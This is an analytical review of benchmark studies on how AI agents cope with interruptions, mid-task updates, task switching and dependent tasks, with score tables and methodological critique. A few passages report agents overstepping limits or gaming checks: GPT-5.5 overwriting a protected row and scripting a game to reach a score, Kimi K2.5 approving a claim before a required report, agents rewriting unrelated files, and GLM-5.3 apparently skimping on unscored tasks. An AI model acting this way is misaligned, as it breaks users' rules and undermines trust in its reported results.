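The comparison with a complete request has been made for models that work without tools. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) used mathematics and programming problems to test reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

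For the mathematics, the researchers changed a condition in each problem, such as the value of a variable, and prepared an update that changed it back. They recorded a model's full reasoning on the altered problem, cut it off at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the update and let the model continue. They could then compare the result with that of a model given the original problem from the start. When models received the altered problems without the update, they gave almost none of the original answers, which rules out the possibility that they were remembering answers from their training.

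Late updates reduced accuracy by up to 60% compared with having the whole problem at the start. InterruptBench does not determine this loss, F − U. Part of the loss came from how the update was delivered. Wu and colleagues placed it inside the model's own reasoning, which often went on to question whether the update was genuine. In one programming problem, an update changed a range of scores from [0, y] to [1, y]. The model's reasoning pointed out the contradiction with the original statement and went back and forth between the two. When the update came 30% of the way through, GPT-5 labelled roughly 80% of the errors as the result of such "self-doubt". GPT-OSS showed little of it.

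Wu and colleagues then followed each update with a short note in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. With this note, the loss disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank, but did not disappear, on competition mathematics and programming. Putting the update in a new user message also worked better than inserting it without the note.

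An agent's harness normally delivers new messages between tool calls and clearly marks them as coming from the user or a colleague, so the 60% figure probably overstates the loss that doubt alone would cause an office agent. But the experiment leaves out the part of the work that went wrong on the map site, because a model solving a mathematics problem has no forms, files or drafts to correct. It also excludes most commercial models, because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

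Redoing work after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems with the added note, GPT-OSS used at most 110% of the reasoning it needed without an update, even when the update came late.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of following the update and neglecting the rest of the task. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during the work as a new goal and lost track of the original request. After the 11:30 message, such an agent might remove the travel payments but forget to list the payments without receipts. OpenAI says that Astra handles these messages better, but gives no measurement of the improvement.

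Some interruptions change only the time available. When Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning and answer, several kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning often appeared in code comments. Models asked to hurry did about as well as before on easy problems, but on hard ones some stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A manager's request to finish the audit a bit sooner might therefore make it much worse.

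### Changes that the agent has to notice

In all of these experiments, the update goes straight to the model, whereas a colleague's email might sit unread while the agent works in a spreadsheet. Ten of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* change while the agent is working, and the updates can arrive as emails or chat messages.

In one of these tasks, an accountant asks the agent to fill in the month's purchase orders according to a manager's rules. The rules are in a chat channel, with some clarifications in private messages. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager reverses an earlier decision and allows a camera for the marketing team. Later she raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier. A small notification appears in the corner of the screen each time. The agent has to open the message, work out which entries it affects, and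 correct any it has already made.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it also changed the protected row and missed the Salesforce approval. *OSWorld 2.0* calls the general problem "stale grounding", where agents treat incoming messages as background noise and keep working from the old rules. But overwriting a protected row is unrelated to the messages and would also lower the score on a version of the task without them.

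The scores for the ten tasks don't show a clear penalty for changes during the work:

| Model | Changing tasks, completed in full | All tasks, completed in full | Changing tasks, partial score | All tasks, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 13.9–18.2% | 45.1% | 48.9–49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 13.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
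| MiniMax M3 | 0.0% | 4.6% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.0% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% |

The ranges for Opus cover two ways of sending tool calls. *OSWorld 2.0* lists changing environments among the features that agents handle worst. Yet the two strongest models in the table completed a larger share of these tasks than of the rest of the benchmark, although their partial scores were slightly lower. Sonnet's partial score was about half its overall one. These differences mean little because there are only ten tasks, so each success moves the completion rate by ten points.

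Some successes also don't show whether an agent notices changes. For example, in a task built around the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.5 reached the required score by running a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. To measure how much the messages hurt performance in the purchase-order task, testers would have to rerun it with the final rules in place from the start.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the original experiments, fully completing 20.6% of the 108 tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the full-completion rate, whereas OpenAI reports the partial score, so reported scores for this benchmark can differ by a factor of two or more.

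Newer models score much higher. On the tasks that run without internet access, OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.3% of the tasks in full, according to a leaderboard kept by Steel, a company that makes browser software for agents. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 77.9% and completed 41.7% in full, but on modified tasks with modified grading, so its result isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 20.6%. These totals cover many kinds of task. They show that agents have become better at long computer work, but they don't measure how much better agents have become at noticing a change.

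An agent may also fail to respond to a change because it never sees it. Most agents that operate a screen look at one screenshot after each action. In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks in which something important happens between two screenshots. In one, a message about a cache error appears briefly, and an agent that misses it keeps clicking "Login" instead of "Refresh". More careful planning could help an agent that sees a notification and ignores it, but an agent whose screenshots never include the notification needs a harness that records what happens between its actions.

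### Changes between one day and the next

The changes in *ClawMark* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) happen while the agent is not working. Each of its 100 tasks lasts two to six simulated working days, and the agent gets a message at the start of each day. Between days, the software adds emails, moves appointments and rewrites records. The morning message announces slightly over half of these changes, and the agent has to discover the rest by checking the files, inbox, calendar, knowledge base and spreadsheets again.

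In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for a warehouse fire over six days. Overnight, a sensor log and a new access record appear, and somebody overwrites the table of rates. An agent that reuses the rates it read the day before will calculate the wrong amount, even though its earlier work was correct.

The best agents completed few tasks in full. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest partial score, 75.8%. For the 73 tasks that last exactly three days, Meng and colleagues scored each day separately:

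| Model | Day 1 | Day 2, after the first outside change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.7% | 57.9% |

Six of the seven models scored lower on the second day than on the first, and all six were still below their first-day scores on the third. Most of the drops are probably too large to be due to chance, since overall scores varied by only 1.0 and 2.8 points when Meng and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times with GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6.

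The change in the environment is only one possible cause. Each day has its own checks, and the second day's may be harder. Mistakes from the first day also carry over, because the agent starts the second day with whatever it left behind. A tester could separate these causes by starting agents on the second day from the same correct set of files, with and without the overnight change.

The results for individual checks give more direct evidence. Agents failed 56.5% of the checks labelled as testing whether they had noticed an unannounced change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. The difference is large, but the label covers just 45 checks, each applied to seven models. Agents also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had recorded their results in the right system, which has no special connection with change. An agent that noticed the new rates but never entered the new amount could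 also fail a check on the unannounced change. Telling only half of the agents about the same change would show how much of the failure comes from not looking for changes.

Agents also sometimes act when they should wait for an update. In a car insurance task, the agent must not approve a claim before a technical report arrives. On the third day, the repair shop sends a revised quote and the claimant presses for a quick decision. Kimi K2.5 passed seven other checks that day, including ones on analysing the quote and spotting contradictions, but it approved the claim a day before the report came. The early approval lowered its score for the task from 58.1% to 48.8%.

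## Interruptions that force a switch to another task and back

When the agent returns from the 10:00 meeting at 10:30, it still has the same 300 payments to match to the same receipts, so if the meeting makes the audit worse, the cause is leaving the work and returning to it. An agent can fail at any of the steps that such an interruption requires: noticing the signal, stopping at a safe point, recording its progress, doing the other work, recovering the first task and finishing it.

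The agent may notice an interruption by reading a message or checking the time. It rarely has to switch tasks in the middle of a tool call, but stopping safely is still hard because an operation it has started may keep running. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for agents that talk, notes that silencing an agent doesn't necessarily stop a pending operation. In the audit, an export the agent starts from the finance system at 9:59 might overwrite its list of checked payments during the meeting.

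People often use the few seconds between the telephone ringing and answering it to memorize where they stopped and what comes next. An agent needs to note this down only if compaction removes the record of its work. It may then have only a line such as "payments 1 to 140 checked, nine without receipts", which gives its place in the audit but not the rules it was applying, such as what counts as a valid receipt. Even an agent that has both its place and the rules can fail at the last step, for example by running out of time or sending the wrong file.

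### Leaving for a meeting on time

Trainee-Bench treats its scheduled meetings as "preemptive signals". According to KnowledgeXLab's *EvoEnv*, the documentation for the software that runs the test, every tool call moves a virtual clock forward by a set amount, and the software adds the current time to the result that the agent sees. This makes the signal fairly easy to notice, because the agent only has to compare that time with the meeting time.

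*The Agent's First Day* divides the tasks into four types and gives six models a checkpoint score for each. Three of the types are time management, information extraction and task modelling. Time management covers scheduling meetings and dropping current work to attend them. Information extraction includes audits, and task modelling requires the agent to write optimisation code, such as code to plan an advertising campaign.

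| Model | All tasks, completed in full | Time management | Information extraction | Task modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 23% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Grok-4 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14% | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL completed the fewest tasks but did at least as well on time management as Gemini-3-Flash, which completed the most. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models are almost level on time management, so leaving work on time doesn't explain the differences in how many tasks they completed. All six time-management scores are multiples of 1/134, so there were probably 134 checkpoints, of which Qwen3-VL passed 98, Gemini-3-Flash 93 and GPT-5.1 only 62. The paper doesn't explain GPT-5.1's low score. GPT-5.1 made few tool calls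 per day (62 on average), but GPT-4o made even fewer (51).

These scores also give little information about whether agents return to interrupted work. An agent that attended the meeting and never reopened the audit could still get full marks for time management. It would lose points for information extraction, but so would an agent that returned promptly and added up the payments incorrectly. Comparing the same day with and without the meeting could distinguish these two failures, but Trainee-Bench has no version without it.

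The harness also does part of the recording. During compaction, it instructs a separate summariser to list the files, scripts and messages involved so that the agent doesn't repeat an action. An agent may therefore return to the audit with good notes written by the summariser.

### One coding task, with and without four others

For programming, *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Trainee-Bench lacks. It uses 200 tasks from 19 Python projects. Each task is split into several requests that reach the agent one at a time. The first request comes from the original bug report or proposal. Later ones come mainly from comments reviewers made before the project accepted the change, though the researchers added some. Each request adds to the earlier ones and never replaces them.

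One task concerns Click, a library for building command-line programs. A programmer can set the default of a flag, an option that a user can switch on, to True. This default should stay True for an ordinary yes-or-no flag, but if the flag stands for some other value, such as an output format, True should mean that the program uses that value by default. The first request is to implement this distinction, and a later one extends it to defaults that a function computes while the program is running.

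Each task runs twice, in separate sessions. If task A has three requests, the uninterrupted session is

A1, A2, A3, submit

and the switched session might be

A1, B1, C1, D1, E1, A2, B2, C2, D2, E2, A3, submit,

where B to E are four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Deleting their requests from the switched schedule gives back the uninterrupted one exactly. The median switched session has 22 requests, 15 moves from one task to another, and three returns to task A.

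Every task has its own copy of the project's files, so work on one task can't overwrite work on another. Each message names the folder to work in and states the new requirement, but doesn't describe the agent's earlier work there. To recall that work, the agent can use the files as it left them and a single conversation that now covers five tasks. The harness can compact this conversation as usual.

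At the end, the agent submits its changes to task A as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The testing software applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some of these tests (seven in the Click task) fail without the change and should now pass, while the rest (732 in the Click task) already passed and must keep passing. Task A counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes. The agent's work on B, C, D and E doesn't affect the score.

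This design mainly tests the last two steps of a preemption, recovering the task and finishing it. The agent doesn't have to watch for a signal, because the next message sends it to another folder. It leaves a task when it considers the current request done or when its time runs out, so it usually isn't interrupted partway through a request. The task is often unfinished only because more requirements are coming.

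### What the switching cost

Chang and colleagues tested seven models in five coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 5 and the two GPT-5.6 models ran at a medium reasoning setting. The table shows the share of tasks resolved and the loss in percentage points. In the "nearby" half of the tasks, the interrupting tasks changed different files from those changed in task A, but in at least one of the same folders. In the "distant" half, they shared no folders with task A.

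| Model | Uninterrupted | Switched | Loss | Loss, nearby work | Loss, distant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
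| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

All seven agents resolved fewer tasks in the switched sessions, by 11.5 points on average. A small loss doesn't always mean that an agent copes well with switching. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6.5 points, but it resolved fewer tasks to begin with, so the loss was more than a fifth of its successes.

The ranking changed only because GLM-5.3 rose from third place to first, while the other six kept their order. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 in the switched sessions is 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200, which is too small to mean much. Its gap with Kimi K3 is more striking, at 8.5 points with interruptions compared with one point without them.

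Unless the token figures are wrong, GLM-5.3 did little work on the interrupting tasks, which may be why it resumed task A so well. The scoring didn't penalise it for this. Over a switched session, it used about 15.0 million tokens, of which 12.5 million went on returning to task A. The remaining 2.5 million had to cover the first request, the submission and all the work on the other four tasks. That is half of what GLM-5.3 used for an uninterrupted session on one task. For the other six models, the same remainder was between 3.4 and 8.9 times an uninterrupted session.

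Agents lost an average of 14.9 points when the interrupting work was in different folders, compared with 8.1 when it was nearby. All seven models showed this pattern, even though an agent could more easily confuse two changes in the same part of a project. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may give the agent knowledge it can reuse when it returns to the original task.

Without interruptions, five of the seven models did slightly better on the tasks from the distant half than on those from the nearby half, so the distant half's tasks weren't harder in themselves. However, the two halves contain different tasks, so something else about them could explain the gap. Running the same task A once with nearby interruptions and once with distant ones would settle this.

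Switched sessions also used between 3.1 and 11.9 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones, according to the paper's table, although its text gives a range of 4.5 to 11.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest increase, from 8.6 million to 102 million. Most of the extra tokens usually went on the other four tasks, so the total increase doesn't measure how many extra tokens switching itself required.

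The stages in which the agent returned to task A are a better guide to how interruptions affect token use. For Claude Opus 5, these stages alone used 5.3 million tokens, compared with 3.1 million for the whole task without interruptions. It made only slightly more calls to the model (73 compared with 65), but each call processed about 73,000 tokens instead of 48,000. The count includes earlier text every time the model reprocesses it, so a long history of other people's requests makes each later step use more tokens.

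### Two sessions that went wrong

Chang and colleagues read recorded sessions and describe two recurring errors. An agent may lose track of an earlier requirement or decision, or it may mix details from another task into the one it has resumed.

The Click task is their example of a lost requirement. In the uninterrupted session, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distinguished between the two kinds of flag, then applied the same rule to computed defaults, and passed every test. In the switched session, it distinguished between them for computed defaults but not for fixed ones, and failed four of the seven new tests.

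In this session, the agent made its mistake before the first interruption, when it decided that the project met the first request and left the code for fixed defaults unchanged. The two sessions had therefore diverged while their instructions were still the same. The interruptions didn't cause the mistake, though they may have kept the agent from catching it. Each task ran only once in each condition, so a single pair of sessions can differ by chance. In another session with task switching, the same model returned to a graph-drawing task several times, built on its earlier work and passed all 66 tests.

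The second example comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code. After working on the four other tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right folder and made the intended repair. But when told to submit, it went through the changes in all five folders and failed to produce a patch that the software could apply. In its uninterrupted session, it had passed all 13 tests.

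This error looks like it resulted from switching. The uninterrupted session also had five folders, but the agent had been asked to work in only one. But the agent had recovered the task and failed only when submitting the work. If the harness had taken the changes directly from task A's folder, the repair might have passed. Similarly, an office agent could finish the audit correctly but also attach the draft budget to the email. The 11.5-point loss combines such failures with faulty code and sessions that ended early.

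### How much of the loss comes from switching

A switched session contains four extra tasks and several times as much text, which may be enough to cause errors by itself. An agent that completed all the other work before it even opened task A might therefore do just as badly. A third kind of session would help to separate these explanations:

B1, B2, C1, C2, D1, D2, E1, E2, A1, A2, A3, submit.

Chang and colleagues didn't test a session with the same requests and roughly the same amount of text in which the agent stays on task A until it is finished. If the agent did as badly there as in the switched session, the cause would be the long history, but if it did as well as in the uninterrupted session, the cause would be the switching.

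The results on this question are only suggestive. Nearby and distant interruptions both add four tasks, so the difference in their effects suggests that the content of the added work matters as well as its length. An add-on that selects the history relevant to the current task removed most of the loss for the two models tested with it, but it makes the history both shorter and less mixed, so this result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

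The distinction hardly matters to a developer who keeps one long conversation open for everything, because both effects come with that way of working. But 11.5 points is probably an overestimate of how hard it is for agents just to resume a task.

The choice of tasks could also have enlarged the loss. Chang and colleagues selected the 200 tasks partly by "earlier execution outcomes" and don't explain how they used these outcomes. Removing tasks that no agent could solve would do no harm. But if they favoured tasks that agents had solved without interruptions but failed when interrupted, the average loss would be larger than for ordinary coding tasks. They fixed the selection before the reported runs, so chance results in those runs couldn't influence it, but tasks that are unusually sensitive to switching could still be over-represented.

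Time limits are also a concern. An agent has 900 seconds for each attempt at a request. The main text allows at most three continuations after a time-out per session, whereas an appendix seems to allow three retries per request. If the limit applies to the session, a switched run has three continuations for about 22 requests, while an uninterrupted run may have the same number for only about five. Work on B or C could then use up the continuations that task A needs later. A longer history may also slow down each model call, so the agent gets less done in 900 seconds. A run that never reaches the submission counts as a failure, and a longer session has more chances to break down before that point.

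These problems cast more doubt on the size of the loss than on whether there was one. Seven different models all did worse, and even the smallest loss was 12 tasks out of 200. But the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from leaving a task and returning to it, and how much came from the session being longer and busier.

### Returning to a route

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) interrupts a robot in a simulated house as it visits a list of targets, such as a refrigerator and then a book. When a more urgent errand arrives, the robot finishes going to its current target, does the errand, and then continues with the next target on the list. By then it may be in another room, so it has to find its way from a new starting point.

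The PIFR benchmark has sessions with one interruption, two in succession, or one inside another. A visit succeeds if the agent stops within 25 centimetres of a position from which the target is visible. The researchers tested five navigation systems on three collections of tasks, giving 45 combinations of system, collection and interruption type for familiar goals. In 24 of the 45, the success rate was higher for the first target after a return than for all targets. For example, on the PIFR-GOAT collection, the system MTU3D reached 61.1% of the targets that came directly after a return from a single interruption, and 52.8% of all targets.

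On this collection, MTU3D's overall rate fell to 42.9% with two interruptions and 44.3% with one interruption inside another. But these sessions are also longer, averaging 11.6 and 12.3 visits across the benchmark, compared with 9.2 for sessions with one interruption. There is no uninterrupted version of the sessions for comparison.

Returning after a second interruption wasn't consistently harder than returning after the first. The success rate of the researchers' own system fell from 53.8% after the first interruption to 38.7% after the second on one collection, but rose from 44% to 66% on another.

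Resuming therefore doesn't appear to be especially difficult in these tests, probably because the software repeats the instruction for the next target when the agent returns, so the agent doesn't have to remember it. The agent also always completes its current target before it leaves, so it never has to reconstruct a half-finished step. In an equivalent office test, someone would tell the agent "Now check payment 141" when it came back from the meeting.

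### Returning to a spoken report

Voice agents face a small version of the same problem when somebody interrupts them. According to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, most tests check whether the agent stops talking or continues appropriately, but few check the state of the task afterwards. One exception is *IHBench* (2026), which tests 27 configurations of audio models on conversations from ten business fields. It scores how well the agent recovers from six kinds of interruption and whether it still does what the task requires. Closed models recovered more reliably than open-weight ones in these tests.

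*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably five commercial voice agents return to an unfinished report. While the agent reads out a five-item report, a simulated user interrupts. In one version, the user asks for a pause and comes back later. In the other, the user asks a question about the report. The agent has explicit instructions to continue from where it stopped, and starting again from the beginning counts as a failure. Both versions use the same 20 scenarios.

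| Voice agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items left out, pause | Items left out, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

On average, the agents resumed 74% of the reports after a pause and 49% after a question. Realtime 2 almost never resumed, which lowered both averages, but the other four agents also did worse after a question. Each agent had only 20 cases for each type of interruption, so GPT Live's gap of 10 percentage points is a difference of two cases. The gaps for Grok and Realtime 1.5 are much larger.

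Every agent answered the interrupting question, but the earlier obligation got lost. He and colleagues suggest that a request to pause makes it clearer that the user wants to hear the rest, while a question gives the agent something new to complete. If they are right, the meeting in the invented day is more likely to make the agent lose its earlier obligation than a coffee break of the same length, because the agent finishes something during the meeting.

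An agent may resume after an interruption but continue from the wrong place. Gemini 3.8 Live started again after 90% of the pauses, but left out 43% of the items. Part of the difficulty is specific to speech, because an agent can send audio faster than the user's device plays it. After an interruption, the testing software usually discards whatever the user hasn't heard, so an agent that counts everything it has sent as delivered will skip those items. An office agent could also record its progress incorrectly by marking payments as checked when it opens the receipts instead of after it compares them.

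The success of GPT Live also shows that a model can resume work almost perfectly in one setting and still lose track of it in another. For reasoning and tool use, He and colleagues paired GPT Live with GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that lost 13 points in the switched coding sessions. A five-item report is much easier to keep track of than a software change with several rounds of requirements, and the voice agent runs in different software.

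## Dependencies between tasks

In the switched coding sessions, every task had its own copy of the project's files, so a mistake in one task couldn't affect another. In the invented day, the budget plan depends on the audit's total, so an error in the total will make the plan wrong even if the agent makes no new mistakes while writing it.

### Four relations between tasks

Tasks can affect one another in at least four ways. The last two examples in the table add new details to the invented day.

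| Relation | Example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Needed output | The budget plan starts from the audit's total | A wrong total makes the plan wrong |
| Discovery | The manager asks for the plan during the meeting | An agent that skips the meeting never starts the plan |
| Shared record | A colleague asks the agent to delete duplicates from the payment list it is auditing | The total changes if the agent deletes them after adding up |
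| Mutual revision | The plan needs the audit's figures for each department, but drafting the plan shows that some payments are under the wrong department | Doing each task only once leaves an error in at least one |

A dependency graph shows which steps have to wait for others. The original day has five: check the payments (C), attend the meeting (M), read the message about travel (U), calculate the final total (T) and write the plan (P). An arrow means that the step on its left must come first:

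C → T, U → T, T → P, M → P

The agent finds a valid order by repeatedly picking any step whose prerequisites are complete. C, M and U have none, so any of them can come first. T becomes available after C and U, and P after T and M. Eight orders satisfy these dependencies. The schedule rules out six of them, because the meeting comes before the message and the agent has checked only 140 payments when the meeting starts. The remaining two are M, C, U, T, P and M, U, C, T, P, which differ only in whether the agent finishes checking before 11:30.

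At 9:00, however, the agent can't draw this graph, because it knows about the audit but not about the plan or the travel payments. It has to add steps as it learns of them.

Mutual revision adds an arrow from the plan (P) back to the total (T). Each step then depends on the other, so no valid order exists. People get around this by drafting a provisional total, then a first plan, then a corrected total, then a second plan, and so on until nothing changes.

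### Why a chain lowers the score

Suppose an agent does each of three tasks correctly with probability 0.8, as long as it starts from correct information. If the tasks are independent, it completes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 of them on average. In a strict chain, a task can succeed only if the one before it did, so the expected number is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95.

The average score falls from 80% to 65% when the tasks are linked, although the agent is equally skilled in both cases. A lower score on linked tasks therefore does not prove that an agent handles dependencies badly. The effect grows with the number of linked tasks. For n tasks, each with success probability p, the expected number completed is p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p), which for ten tasks at 0.8 is 3.6 instead of 8.

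The expected number of correct tasks also depends on the shape of the graph. If one task feeds two others that don't depend on each other, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.08. The chance of getting all three tasks right is 0.512 in every one of these cases, so a benchmark that counted only days with every task right would show no difference between them.

The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and repairs an earlier mistake. One that does will score above 1.95.

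### Bugs fixed on top of earlier fixes

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread through real software. They collected 100 chains of bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain come from the same project, in the order its developers fixed them, and the fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change.

Each agent worked through the chains under two main conditions. In one, the researchers applied the developers' own earlier fixes before each bug. In the other, the agent continued from the code it had left after the previous bug. The agent started a new conversation for each bug in both conditions, so only the state of the code differed.

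Across seven models, each tested with three ways of managing its context, the average success rate per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. The table below breaks down the results by position, and its last column applies the strict-chain calculation to the success rates with correct earlier fixes.

| Bug in the chain | Correct earlier fixes | Agent's own earlier fixes | Strict-chain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
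| First | 55.4% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Second | 62.8% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Third | 64.9% | 21.9% | 22.5% |

The decline in the middle column almost exactly matches the prediction for a strict chain. Harder bugs don't explain it, because the later bugs were slightly easier than the first when the earlier fixes were correct. The share of chains solved completely changed little, from 20.0% to 17.0%, as the calculation predicts.

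The figures match more closely than the underlying behaviour does. If the chains were perfectly strict, agents could solve the third bug only after solving the earlier ones, and its 21.9% solve rate would equal the 17.0% rate for whole chains. Some agents evidently solved it after missing an earlier bug, while others failed to solve later bugs for different reasons.

The tests could also create part of the chain. To solve a bug, an agent must also pass the tests that already pass in the correctly repaired project. If these include a test for the first bug, an agent that missed that bug fails the second too, however good its second fix is. As with the overlooked travel message described earlier, the choice is whether to count one mistake once or twice.

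Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the same agent solved the bug when the earlier fixes were correct. In the setting that kept the full history, about 48% of the later failures were chain errors. Some of these were probably due to chance, since an agent may solve a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next even if nothing has changed.

Some chain errors occurred because agents changed more code than the task required. In the amaranth project, the developers' fix changed four files, but an agent also rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

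Doing too little was about nine times as common among the errors the researchers could trace to one shared file. In MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two the bug report named. It later made the right change for another bug, but a test still failed because the supporting changes were missing.

It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake in MONAI, since it did what the report asked. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier reports. A finance agent would be in the same position if a manager asked for a total at 9:00 and complained at 16:00 that it had no breakdown by department.

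Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9% compared with 36.5%), although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%.

The researchers measured this loss only on chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of the bugs when given correct earlier fixes. This selection keeps impossible bugs from hiding the effect of the chain. In ordinary maintenance, more bugs are too hard even with correct earlier fixes, so a smaller share of the failures would come from earlier work.

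### Longer projects with branching dependencies

In a chain, each task has one predecessor, but a software project usually has several lines of work that split and rejoin. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 98 milestones from the histories of seven projects, with 109 dependencies between them. A milestone is a group of code changes that serve one purpose. The agent receives each milestone after submitting all of that milestone's prerequisites, and its code carries over from one milestone to the next.

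The score for a milestone combines two measures. Recall, R, is the share of the required new tests that pass. Precision, P, compares the new tests the agent fixed with the old tests it broke:

P = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1), score = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 100 old tests has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15, so its score is 0.26. If those tests stay broken, they can lower the scores on later milestones too.

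Agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from the correct code. When they built on their own work, the best result was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. Scores were lower for milestones that came later or had more layers of prerequisites. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke more and more of what already worked.

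This comparison is more confounded than the one in ChainSWE. An agent in the continuous condition inherits its own errors and also works through a much longer job, and both could contribute to the gap. The models are also several generations old, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

*EvoArena* (2026) prevents an agent's errors from carrying over from one step to the next. In its software chains, each step adds to the code from the reference history instead of the agent's own changes. The agent must still cope with a changing project, since 29.8% of the later milestones modify a file that an earlier one had already changed.

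None of these designs covers tasks that can each require changes to the other. Deng and colleagues check that their graph contains no loops, because milestones that depend on each other could never be completed. ChainSWE presents bugs in chronological order and never sends the agent back to an earlier one. An agent that could revise its first fix after seeing the third bug, as a programmer would, might do considerably better.

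### Assignments that appear during a meeting

Trainee-Bench mainly tests discovery. *The Agent's First Day* calls one task an informational prerequisite for another if the agent must do the first to learn something it needs for the second. For example, an agent may learn of a new assignment only by attending the meeting where a manager announces it.

An agent that misses the meeting where a new assignment is given loses the points for both attending and the assignment, even if it could have done the work. To check whether it could, a tester could run the same day again with the assignment in writing from the start. If the agent then wrote a good budget plan, the missed meeting would explain why it lost the assignment points the first time.

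Because Trainee-Bench draws its tasks at random, it has few links of the other kinds. A randomly chosen audit seldom produces a number that a randomly chosen advertising campaign needs. Two tasks are also unlikely to change the same file, because every name must be unique. *The Agent's First Day* admits that its combinations of tasks lack "complex causal inter-dependencies" and proposes "rigid causal chains" for future versions. A high score on the current version therefore doesn't show that an agent can carry a correction from an audit into a budget.

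Some single tasks in Trainee-Bench do contain a chain, and an experiment with hints shows its effect. GPT-4o had to read the density of potential customers from maps of a city and then choose advertising channels within a budget:

| Help given | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Correct density data | 0.62 |
| Correct method for choosing channels | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

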